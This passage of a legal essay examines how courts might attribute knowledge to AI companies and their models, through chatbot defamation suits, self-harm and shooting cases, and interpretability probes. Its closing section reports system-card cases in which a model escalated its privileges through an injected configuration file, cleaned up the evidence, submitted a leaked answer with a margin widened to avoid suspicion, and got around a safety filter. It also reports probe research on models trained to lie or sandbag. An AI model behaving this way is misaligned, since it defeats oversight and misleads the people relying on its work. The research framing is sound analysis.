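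The main objection to saying that a program knows something is that knowing involves being aware, and a program isn't aware of anything. *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, an article on the AI Laws blog, suggests drawing a face on a volleyball and naming it to see how easily people attribute personalities to objects. Saying that a trading program "knew" the order book was thin could be the same kind of error.

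Chopra replies that claims about knowledge are about what someone or something can do with information. A man asked in the street whether he knows the time will say yes while reaching for his phone. He hasn't seen the time yet, but he can easily find out. This shows that people can count as knowing things they aren't currently thinking about, but awareness may still be necessary, since the man will be aware of the time once he looks and the program never will be.

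The reply is more convincing as an account of what some legal rules require. A business can have notice of a letter that nobody there has opened. Similarly, a court could hold the café chain responsible for information that its agent had and could use, without deciding whether the agent was aware of it. This is easier to accept when the court is deciding who pays for a pricing error than when it is deciding whether someone deserves punishment.

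The café agent might meet all four conditions. If it had the chain's old invoices at $400 a sack and ordered far more than usual because of the new price, it could clearly use the information that $4 was abnormally cheap. An expert could test whether it could also recognise a mistake by running it again with the same price labelled as a clearance sale. If it acted differently, that would be some evidence that the agent knew about the error when it placed the order, although no human did.

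A company could try to avoid this result by giving its agent less information. An agent that never sees old invoices cannot tell that $4 is abnormal, just as B2C2's fallback price took no account of prices on other exchanges. A court would then have to ask what information a reasonable company would have given its agent, which brings back an objective standard for the people who set up the agent.

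## False statements about people by chatbots: Walters v. OpenAI

When a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, nobody has chosen the words, and often nobody at the company reads them. This makes it hard to sue over the statement in the United States, where plaintiffs usually have to prove that the speaker was at fault for getting the facts wrong. Some also have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, or at least suspected it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, one of the first such cases to reach a judgment, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

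### The false summary

On 3 May 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the group's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a link. This version of ChatGPT had no internet connection and answered that it couldn't open the document. Riehl kept trying the same link and eventually got a summary in which the foundation was suing Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling its money.

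Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He hosts two national radio shows about gun rights, and he and Riehl had been friends for more than a decade. Riehl already had the real complaint. According to the ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers, Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. He and Walters later tried to get ChatGPT to repeat it, apparently without success.

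### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason ruled without a trial, after the two sides had exchanged evidence. She held that the summary was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasons. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, knew from experience that its answers could be "flat-out fictional", and did not believe this one.

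This reasoning depends heavily on who the reader was. Most people who ask a chatbot about a stranger have no document to compare the answer with. The law also varies by state. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) pointed out that a plaintiff in Delaware does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement.

Walters also had no damages to recover. He conceded that the summary had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law required before he could claim punitive damages. Cason could have decided the case on those grounds alone, but she also ruled on fault, and that ruling matters more to later plaintiffs.

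### Negligence and actual malice

American defamation law has two main levels of fault. Private individuals generally have to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care to get the facts right. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", which the US Supreme Court introduced in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect debate about public affairs. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, it does not require ill will. Public figures must prove it with clear and convincing evidence.

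Recklessness here depends on what the publisher actually thought. A reporter who doesn't make an obvious phone call may be negligent, but is reckless only if they suspected the story was probably false. This requirement is close to the first part of the test for wilful blindness.

Cason found that Walters was a public figure but would have lost under either the negligence or the actual malice standard. On negligence, Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing this kind of error, as Loeb & Loeb notes, and Walters did not rebut the testimony. On actual malice, AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes Cason's conclusion that Walters needed evidence about the specific output. Walters had to show that someone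 at OpenAI had a way of knowing that the output Riehl received would probably be false.

Almost no public figure could meet this standard for a chatbot's first false statement about them. The actual malice rule assumes that somebody wrote or approved the statement and had some belief about it at the time. With a newspaper story, lawyers can question the reporter and the editor. ChatGPT produces its answers in seconds, and there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had seen its answer about Walters before Riehl did.

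The usual circumstantial evidence of actual malice is also less useful when a chatbot made the statement. Courts can infer actual malice when a writer made a story up, because the writer knows it is invented. Language models often generate false details, and even false sources for them, without any employee knowing. Adams still counted Google's allegedly fabricated sources in the plaintiff's favour. That is reasonable when the defendant is a reporter, but a chatbot's fake citation is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believed.

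### What the model might have known

A person who says they can't open a document and then describes its contents is obviously making them up. ChatGPT's earlier reply that it couldn't open the document was part of the text from which it generated the summary, so the model had information that should have ruled the summary out. It is doubtful that the model could use this information, as Chopra's conditions for knowledge require, since it produced the summary anyway. Its internal activity may also have contained signs that the accusation was false, of the kind researchers try to detect with probes.

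Such signs would not have been enough for Walters. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, explains that actual malice concerns the company's knowledge, not its AI's. According to Adams, a plaintiff suing an organisation must "bring home" the state of mind to the people there responsible for the publication. A probe could still matter if the company's engineers saw it flag a particular accusation as probably false, because they would then have reason to doubt the accusation themselves. This gives a company that wants to avoid liability a reason not to use probes.

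A chatbot's statements about its developer are also poor evidence. Robby Starbuck, the conservative activist suing Google in the Delaware case, alleges that its AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives disliked, and told him it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was treating the AI as unreliable except when it helped his case. Adams let both allegations stand because at this stage Delaware requires only that a claim be possible. But a language model normally has no access to its developer's plans or to records of other people's conversations. Unless Google had connected it to such records, it probably made up these answers in the same way as the accusations.

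### Whether a known error rate is reckless

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing ChatGPT when it knew that some answers would be false. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, since a developer would be liable for every mistaken output no matter how careful it had been.

Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day about named people, and one answer in 10,000 falsely accuses someone of a crime. These numbers are invented, but they show what a company can know from an error rate:

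10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 false accusations a day

The company is practically certain that its chatbot will falsely accuse someone on any given day. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that would count as knowing the result. But the company has no reason to suspect any particular answer, because 9,999 out of 10,000 contain no false accusation. Actual malice depends on what the company knew or suspected about the particular statement, so the company lacks it, even though it expects 365,000 false accusations a year.

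This looks too lenient. A drinks company that knows one bottle in 10,000 will explode can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which one. But someone injured by a bottle doesn't have to prove actual malice, so the comparison is a better argument for changing the standard, as the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose, than for finding that OpenAI meets the existing one.

Plaintiffs have a better argument if they focus on a narrower group of answers. Suppose the same chatbot makes 1,500 criminal accusations a day, including the 1,000 false ones. An engineer who knows that two-thirds of the accusations are false knows that any given one is probably false. In Walters's case, the relevant group might be summaries of documents that ChatGPT could not open. Almost every detail in such a summary would be invented. If engineers knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced these summaries, they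 had good reason to think that the next one would be false. Walters offered no evidence of this kind, but a future plaintiff could ask for the developer's test results. A court that followed Cason closely might still require proof that someone knew about the particular answer.

OpenAI's defence relied on its warnings and its work on accuracy. The accuracy work is good evidence against recklessness, because a company that spends heavily on reducing errors is not indifferent to them. The warnings are weaker evidence. They may stop readers from believing a false statement, but they don't show whether the company knew that statement was false, and they do show that it knows about such errors in general.

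AEI welcomes the ruling because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors. But if a warning alone were enough to avoid liability, developers would have less reason to pay for accuracy, since warnings cost almost nothing. Goldman's blog adds that lawsuits like this one would be pointless if disclaimers could always defeat them. It also says that OpenAI, as the market leader, more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it.

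Cason seems right that an overall error rate does not amount to recklessness. The case against a developer is much stronger if the developer knows that errors are concentrated in one kind of answer and could easily block answers of that kind.

### After a complaint

Suppose a woman tells the company that its chatbot says she was convicted of fraud, and she sends proof that she wasn't. Engineers ask the chatbot about her 1,000 times, and the accusation appears in 200 of the answers. The company now knows that the accusation is false and is uncertain only about when it will appear. If 500 people ask about her over the next year and the company does nothing, it should expect about 100 of them to see the accusation.

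A general warning is a poor defence once the company knows the accusation is false. A newspaper could not print a claim it knew was false and rely on a notice saying that newspapers sometimes make mistakes. But if the company's engineers reduced the rate to one answer in 1,000, the accusation would appear about once every two years. It would be hard to call that reckless, even though the company still knows the accusation is false.

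A complaint gives the company this knowledge only about the claim it identifies, and only if the company has good reason to believe the person complaining. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says he complained in May 2025 that an Overview described him as serving a life sentence, and that Google apologised privately. He alleges that another Overview in June 2026 again described him as having a life sentence, without parole. In July, one called him a "successful drug/gun dealer". If he is right, Google had been warned about the life sentence, but no one there would have learned from that warning that the claim about guns was false.

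Keene has to prove actual malice. According to Mealey's, Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking an Overview as fact, but the judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. He let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and Google had not responded by 15 October.

Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and he went on to advise Meta on AI bias. He sued Google that October. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Google's chatbot had also linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Starbuck says he complained publicly in December 2023. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote to him in February that she had been unable to help and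 had resigned.

Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements in the lawsuit, which date from 14 August to 17 October. Adams had not seen the letters, but she thought they might have identified the same 22 statements. It seems unlikely that they covered the whole list, which ranges from stalking to shooting a man in the leg. It is more plausible that they included the Capitol claim, which appears four times. On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case, so Starbuck can now seek evidence of what people at Google knew.

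Google argued that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the AI's output. Adams found little case law on how to apply the "bring home" requirement to AI, and would not rule out that the lawyers were among the people responsible. Actual malice, unlike notice in commercial law, requires somebody to have the relevant state of mind, so a company could be better protected if its lawyers never forward complaints. Courts could prevent this by treating the people who handle complaints about a chatbot as partly responsible for what it publishes afterwards.

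A court in Munich has ruled against Google over AI Overviews that linked companies to a fraud scheme. PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, reports that a similar answer appeared after the companies sent Google a formal legal warning. Richard Connor of the broadcaster Deutsche Welle reports that the judges ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. Google said it would appeal.

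### A plaintiff who may need to prove only negligence

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over statements in AI Overviews that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. PPC Land reports that no government had ever sued the company, and that customers were cancelling contracts because of what they had read. One of these contracts was worth $150,000. Wolf River claims to have lost $24.7 million in 2024 alone.

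The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's suit against Google as much stronger than earlier cases, because Wolf River has evidence of financial losses and does not appear to be a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court. The decision did not address whether Google was at fault.

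If Wolf River is a private figure, it may not have to prove that anyone at Google knew about the false statements. It would still need evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, which Walters lacked. Its complaint says that the Overview cited several sources, none of which mentioned such a lawsuit. An expert could test whether software can compare an accusation with the cited pages before users see it. If an inexpensive check would catch most of these errors without blocking many true statements, Google would have trouble defending its decision not to use one. If the available checks miss most of the errors, Google could argue that even a careful publisher would have made the same mistake.

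## Warnings inside a company's own systems: Raine v. OpenAI

Starbuck and Keene say they told Google that its AI was making false statements about them. A company can also get warnings from its own software. Chatbot companies often run classifiers, programs that score messages for signs of problems such as violence or self-harm, and these can produce scores without anyone reading them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages. If they are right, a court may have to decide whether a company knows what its software has detected.

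### What the family alleges

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family.

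They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and picture he sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. According to Edelson and colleagues, OpenAI could have ended these conversations or sent them to human reviewers, but chose not to do either when users talked about suicide.

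A score of 90% doesn't mean that the user has a 90% chance of coming to harm. It means the message very probably contains self-harm content, which could also be true of a song lyric or an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. But if the scores were accurate probabilities, the 181 highest-scoring messages should have included at least 100 with real self-harm content:

158 × 0.5 + 23 × 0.9 ≈ 100

One such message might be homework. A hundred from the same teenager are much harder to explain that way.

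The software also allegedly missed warning signs, giving a score of 0% to his last picture, a photograph of a noose, while ChatGPT replied to his messages about it with "I know what you're asking". Like any chatbot's statement about itself, the reply is weak evidence that the model knew anything. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations and that doing so "would have revealed" the warning signs, which implies that nobody had done it.

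A court would need to establish when the software produced the scores. If it scored the messages as they arrived, as the family alleges, OpenAI had the warnings while Adam was alive. If someone later ran his saved messages through the same software, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have detected.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. This is mainly an argument about causation. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but they also suggest that its product could repeatedly detect the danger. The complaint's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT presumably includes some of these referrals.

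No jury has heard the case. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped it with other lawsuits over ChatGPT (Murphy, 2026, *Order Re*). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) puts the total at 12 and says the lawsuits would be on hold until a trial judge took over. On 1 December, the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

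### A score, a review and a policy

What OpenAI knew depends on whether anyone read the scores its software produced. If they stayed in an unread log, OpenAI had no actual knowledge of them. Nor was it reckless towards Adam in particular, since nobody can consciously disregard a risk to someone they have never heard of. At most, the scores could then support a finding of constructive knowledge.

The best argument for constructive knowledge comes from commercial law, under which a business can have notice of a letter that nobody opened, or of information that reasonable routines would have passed on. A company that builds software to detect suicidal users, then sends the results nowhere, doesn't seem to have reasonable routines. However, people send letters to tell a business something, and a business can open all of them, whereas a popular chatbot's log may contain billions of scores. It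 would be unreasonable to treat OpenAI as knowing about a single message that scored 55%. It would be much less unreasonable to treat it as knowing about 20 flagged messages in a week from a user whose recorded age was 16, because software could easily have searched for that combination.

Criminal law is less useful here. Gervais and Nay point out that courts convict corporations of crimes even though corporations have no minds. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, accepting that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of knowledge that were innocent on their own. Even the Bank of New England approach adds up only what employees knew, which does not include what a classifier detected.

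Anyone who reviewed a flag had actual knowledge of what the user wrote. That doesn't mean they knew what the user would do, because it is almost never possible to be practically certain that a suicide or an attack will happen. If the reviewer recognises a substantial risk and the company then does nothing without a good reason, the reviewer's awareness of the risk is the main element of recklessness. A reviewer who honestly sees no serious danger is negligent at most, and only if a competent reviewer would have seen it.

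Executives who set a policy of not acting on flags may not know of any individual user, but they know roughly how many users the policy affects. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 630,000 of 900 million people. A company with figures like these for self-harm could be practically certain that some of the users it ignored would die.

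In *Walters*, a known error rate was not enough to show actual malice, which depends on what the publisher believed about a particular statement. Ordinary recklessness doesn't require a belief about the particular case; someone who throws bricks off a roof into a crowded street is reckless without knowing who is below. So a policy of ignoring flags could be reckless even if no one read the individual scores, provided the people who chose the policy understood the risk and had no adequate justification for taking it.

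The justification is likely to be the hardest part of the Raine case. Edelson and colleagues allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI told it to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to "take extra care". The lawyers say that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking. But the May instructions also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, and there is a respectable reason for them, since a flat refusal could leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. Emails and meeting notes about why OpenAI made these changes would be better evidence of recklessness than the 377 flags. They are unlikely to show intent, because the alleged aim of keeping users talking did not depend on any of them dying.

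The family also points out that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics. That shows OpenAI could block a conversation, although recognising a famous lyric is easier than telling whether a teenager is in danger.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint cites test results published that month, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. It had apparently scored 100% on single-question tests. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI knew before April 2025. The answer matters for recklessness but less for negligence, because a careful developer of a chatbot that people use for hours would have tested long conversations before releasing it.

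### Garcia and liability for the design

Some of the family's claims don't depend on the flags. Two are strict liability claims over a defective product, and one of the negligence claims also concerns the product's design. Megan Garcia made similar claims in an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She argued that the service's design was foreseeably dangerous to children, which didn't require her to show that anyone at the company knew about her son.

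In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia v. Character Technologies proceed. Courts had traditionally treated software as information or a service, as Gervais and Nay explain, so plaintiffs had to prove negligence and tie it to a specific human error. Conway instead treated the chatbot as a product for claims about defects in its design. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. Conway answered that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were speech "at this stage" (quoted in Hilbert).

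Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Conway assumed in her ruling that Garcia's allegations were true, which limits the ruling's value to later plaintiffs. The ruling still shows how a company could be liable for a death even if it never monitored anyone's conversations.

If design claims can succeed without the flags, the flags matter most for proving causation and for punitive damages, which usually require something worse than carelessness. Hilbert describes a social media case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a jury found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and awarded punitive damages. Evidence that managers knew about the flags and chose to ignore them could persuade a jury of that, though a log of 377 unread flags might not.

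### Accounts that staff had already reviewed

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before killing herself. Six of the victims were children. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI described its response in a letter from its vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Its software detected the user's account in June 2025, and staff considered whether to ban it and tell the police. They banned it, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for contacting the police. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

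Victims and their families give a different account of the review. In their lawsuits, they allege that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" and that the safety team recommended referring it to the police, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). They also allege that the investigators found a credible threat to real people but were overruled by the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

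Both sides agree that people at OpenAI read the conversations, so the evidence of knowledge is stronger here than in *Raine*. They disagree about what those people concluded. If the reviewers honestly found no credible threat, OpenAI was at most negligent. If they found one and managers overruled them to protect the company's image, that looks like recklessness, because someone with authority was aware of a serious risk and accepted it without good reason. The plaintiffs are suing for negligence, so they don't need to prove recklessness.

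O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its current rules, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company may have learned something since June 2025, so this isn't an admission that its decision then was careless. But it is hard to see why a reasonable company would ever have expected someone planning a shooting to tell a chatbot all three.

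Michigan Public (2026) reports that one family also blames OpenAI for not acting when the conversations continued on the user's second account. OpenAI had software for finding banned users who came back, but it failed. Unless someone connected the two accounts, OpenAI did not have actual knowledge that she had returned. However, it knew that banned users can register again, and banning her without calling the police left the company unable to follow someone it had just judged too dangerous to serve.

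The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs on 8 December but withheld conversations about making weapons. The logs should help show what a competent reviewer would have realised in June 2025, but not what OpenAI's reviewers told their managers.

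A woman suing OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's stalking makes similar allegations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* says that the company allegedly deactivated the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a safety team reviewed it the next day. The account included a conversation called "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting, but it was active again by April 2026. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was "first informed" of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If the allegations are true, that can only refer to when someone outside the company informed it.

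OpenAI has a better argument if nobody had reviewed the user. A victim's widow sued OpenAI after the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company responded that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the university shooting, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) are still investigating the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Neither step is a criminal charge against the company. Oregon's attorney general filed a $2 billion civil suit in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state blames the Tumbler Ridge shooting partly on weak age checks and parental controls. Like Garcia's,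 that claim is about the design and would not require proof of what the reviewers knew.

### The incentive not to look

OpenAI's own precautions produced much of the evidence against it in the Tumbler Ridge cases. If it had never scanned messages for violence, there would have been no flag, no review and no decision to overrule. To avoid creating similar evidence, a company might switch off its classifiers, or keep them running but make sure that no employee sees the results.

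The doctrine of wilful blindness fits badly here because it requires the company to suspect something about a particular user. A company with no classifier may be certain that some of its users are suicidal, yet have no reason to think that any given user probably is. The doctrine would apply to a manager who heard that an account contained plans for a shooting and told staff not to open it, but rarely to a company that decided in advance not to look at anyone's conversations. That decision can also have a good reason, since some people choose a service because its staff can't read what they write. Treating the decision as guilty knowledge would penalise companies for protecting privacy.

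A duty to monitor would address the incentive more directly. If the law holds companies responsible for what reasonable monitoring would have found, a company gains nothing by not looking. Hilbert compares this to a ruling that parents who learn of their child's cyberbullying must keep supervising the child. Owen and Hayes use the Tumbler Ridge case in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* to argue that Canada's planned online safety law should cover chatbots. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it flagged over the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP.

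One objection is that staff would read the private conversations of a huge number of people who pose no danger. Suppose a company flagged 630,000 accounts a week, the number in OpenAI's estimate about psychosis and mania. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 2,600 full-time employees. Users who knew about this might stop confiding in the chatbot, including some it had persuaded to get help.

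Courts have faced this problem with therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later did. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a potential victim if they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous. A dissenting judge warned that patients would stop speaking openly. Therapists already listen to their patients, but a similar duty might require a chatbot company to start monitoring its users' conversations.

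California later gave therapists a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they follow certain steps. Therapists are generally liable only if the patient told them of a serious threat against an identifiable victim, and they can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police. A similar rule could protect chatbot companies whose trained staff quickly review the most serious flags under written criteria, even if the staff sometimes make mistakes.

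A rule that protected only companies that call the police would harm privacy, because they would call about almost everyone, and officers would turn up at the homes of frightened teenagers and crime novelists. The rule should also protect an honest decision not to report. OpenAI would then be protected in the Tumbler Ridge cases if its reviewers applied the company's threshold and found no imminent threat, but not if a public relations team overruled the reviewers.

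A safe harbour seems the best available answer when combined with a duty to monitor, because on its own it does nothing about companies that would rather risk liability than monitor. Monitoring for self-harm would also intrude less on privacy than monitoring for violence. Software can stop discussing methods, show a helpline or alert a parent who has linked their account to their child's, without an employee reading the conversation. With a possible shooting, a person has to read enough of the conversation to decide whether to call the police.

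## Experiments that look for what a model represents while it acts

In the cases so far, courts looked for knowledge in people and in company records. When an AI agent causes the harm, there may also be evidence inside the model. Suppose an expert witness has examined the billing agent that inflated the hospital's invoices, and a lawyer asks whether the agent knew the codes were wrong. "Knew" could mean four things:

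1. The model's internal activity contained the information that the codes were wrong.
2. The model used that information when it produced the codes.
3. The model can report the information.
4. The model was aware of it.

A person who knows something usually meets all four descriptions, so lawyers rarely need to distinguish between them. A language model may meet only some of them, and researchers need different tests for each.

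### Reading information with a probe

As a model processes text, each stage of the calculation produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every word or fragment. Researchers call these numbers activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from them. To build one that detects lies, researchers:

1. collect honest and dishonest answers and label each one,
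2. run the model on the answers and record its activations,
3. fit a weight for each activation, so that the weighted total is high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones, and
4. use the same weights to score new answers.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a new answer lies along it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares several kinds of probe, gives the standard formula:

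P(dishonest) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any total into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the billing model had only two activations, and fitting the probe gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Two invoices produce different activations:

- Invoice A, h = (0.5, 1.5): 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, a score of 0.18
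- Invoice B, h = (2, 0.5): 2 × 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, a score of 0.92

The probe flags an answer that scores above a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold by running the probe on ordinary conversations and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. A score of 0.92 doesn't mean that the answer about invoice B is 92% likely to be a lie, since the proportion of lies in actual use may be very different from the proportion in the training examples.

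Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one of the best-known deception probes in 2025. They trained it on simple statements of fact that a model completed after being told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested it on more realistic deception, such as an AI trading agent that acts on an insider tip and hides this from its manager. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%.

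Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their paper, *Did you lie?*, reports that the published code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. The code set it using the pooled scores of individual words from all the ordinary conversations, although the probe classifies a whole answer by its average score. When they corrected this, detection in one set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

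They also tested whether probes work on models that learned to lie in training, without an instruction in the prompt. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as assuming that the user is a woman while denying knowing the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%. A probe like Goldowsky-Dill's scored 85% on prompted lies but only 52% on the 13 trained models. A probe that reads the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie?" fell from 81% to 65%.

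Newer probes have done much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts and combined activations from several layers and many words. In their clearest test, two models both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it. Nobody could tell the lie from the honest denial by reading the text. Given one of each, the probe scored the lie higher 99.5% of the time.

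The team tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, the probe ranked the lie higher at least 90% of the time. It did worst, at 63%, on a model trained to underperform at maths. These figures look better than balanced accuracy scores partly because ranking two answers doesn't require a threshold. But the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested scored only 75% on the same ranking measure, so most of the improvement seems real.

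### Naming features with a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what researchers already have labelled examples of, but a sparse autoencoder can also find things they weren't looking for. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. This restriction pushes each component to specialise, and many come to respond to something recognisable, such as attempts to get around computer security. Researchers call these components features and name them by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly. The names are interpretations, and a feature called "strategic manipulation" might also respond to a novel about a con artist.

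Anthropic used this method on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two rare cases in which the model broke a rule and then covered it up.

In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to inject code into a configuration file so that the code would run with greater privileges, and it called this approach "sneaky". It also made the code disable itself afterwards, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation were active during this clean-up, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit.

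In the other case, the model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active as the model widened the margin.

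This second case is especially useful to a lawyer because it separates two acts. If a person had done the same, the search would look like an accident and the submission like knowing deception. Evidence about the whole session would make the two hard to tell apart, but activations for each word can show when the change happened.

A feature's name can leave unclear what the feature represents, as a third transcript shows. A safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, so the model left a place for the user to add it later. Features for evasion and policy violation were active, but a model trained to describe activations in words described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the fact that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Most legal rules about knowledge would require only knowledge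 of that fact, but a crime that requires someone to act "willfully" might also require the belief.

Two cover-ups can't show how often the same features are active when a model deletes temporary files for an honest reason, and Anthropic chose these transcripts because the behaviour was already suspicious. The transcripts are good evidence that such information can be present during rule-breaking, but they don't give an error rate.

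### Testing whether the model uses the information

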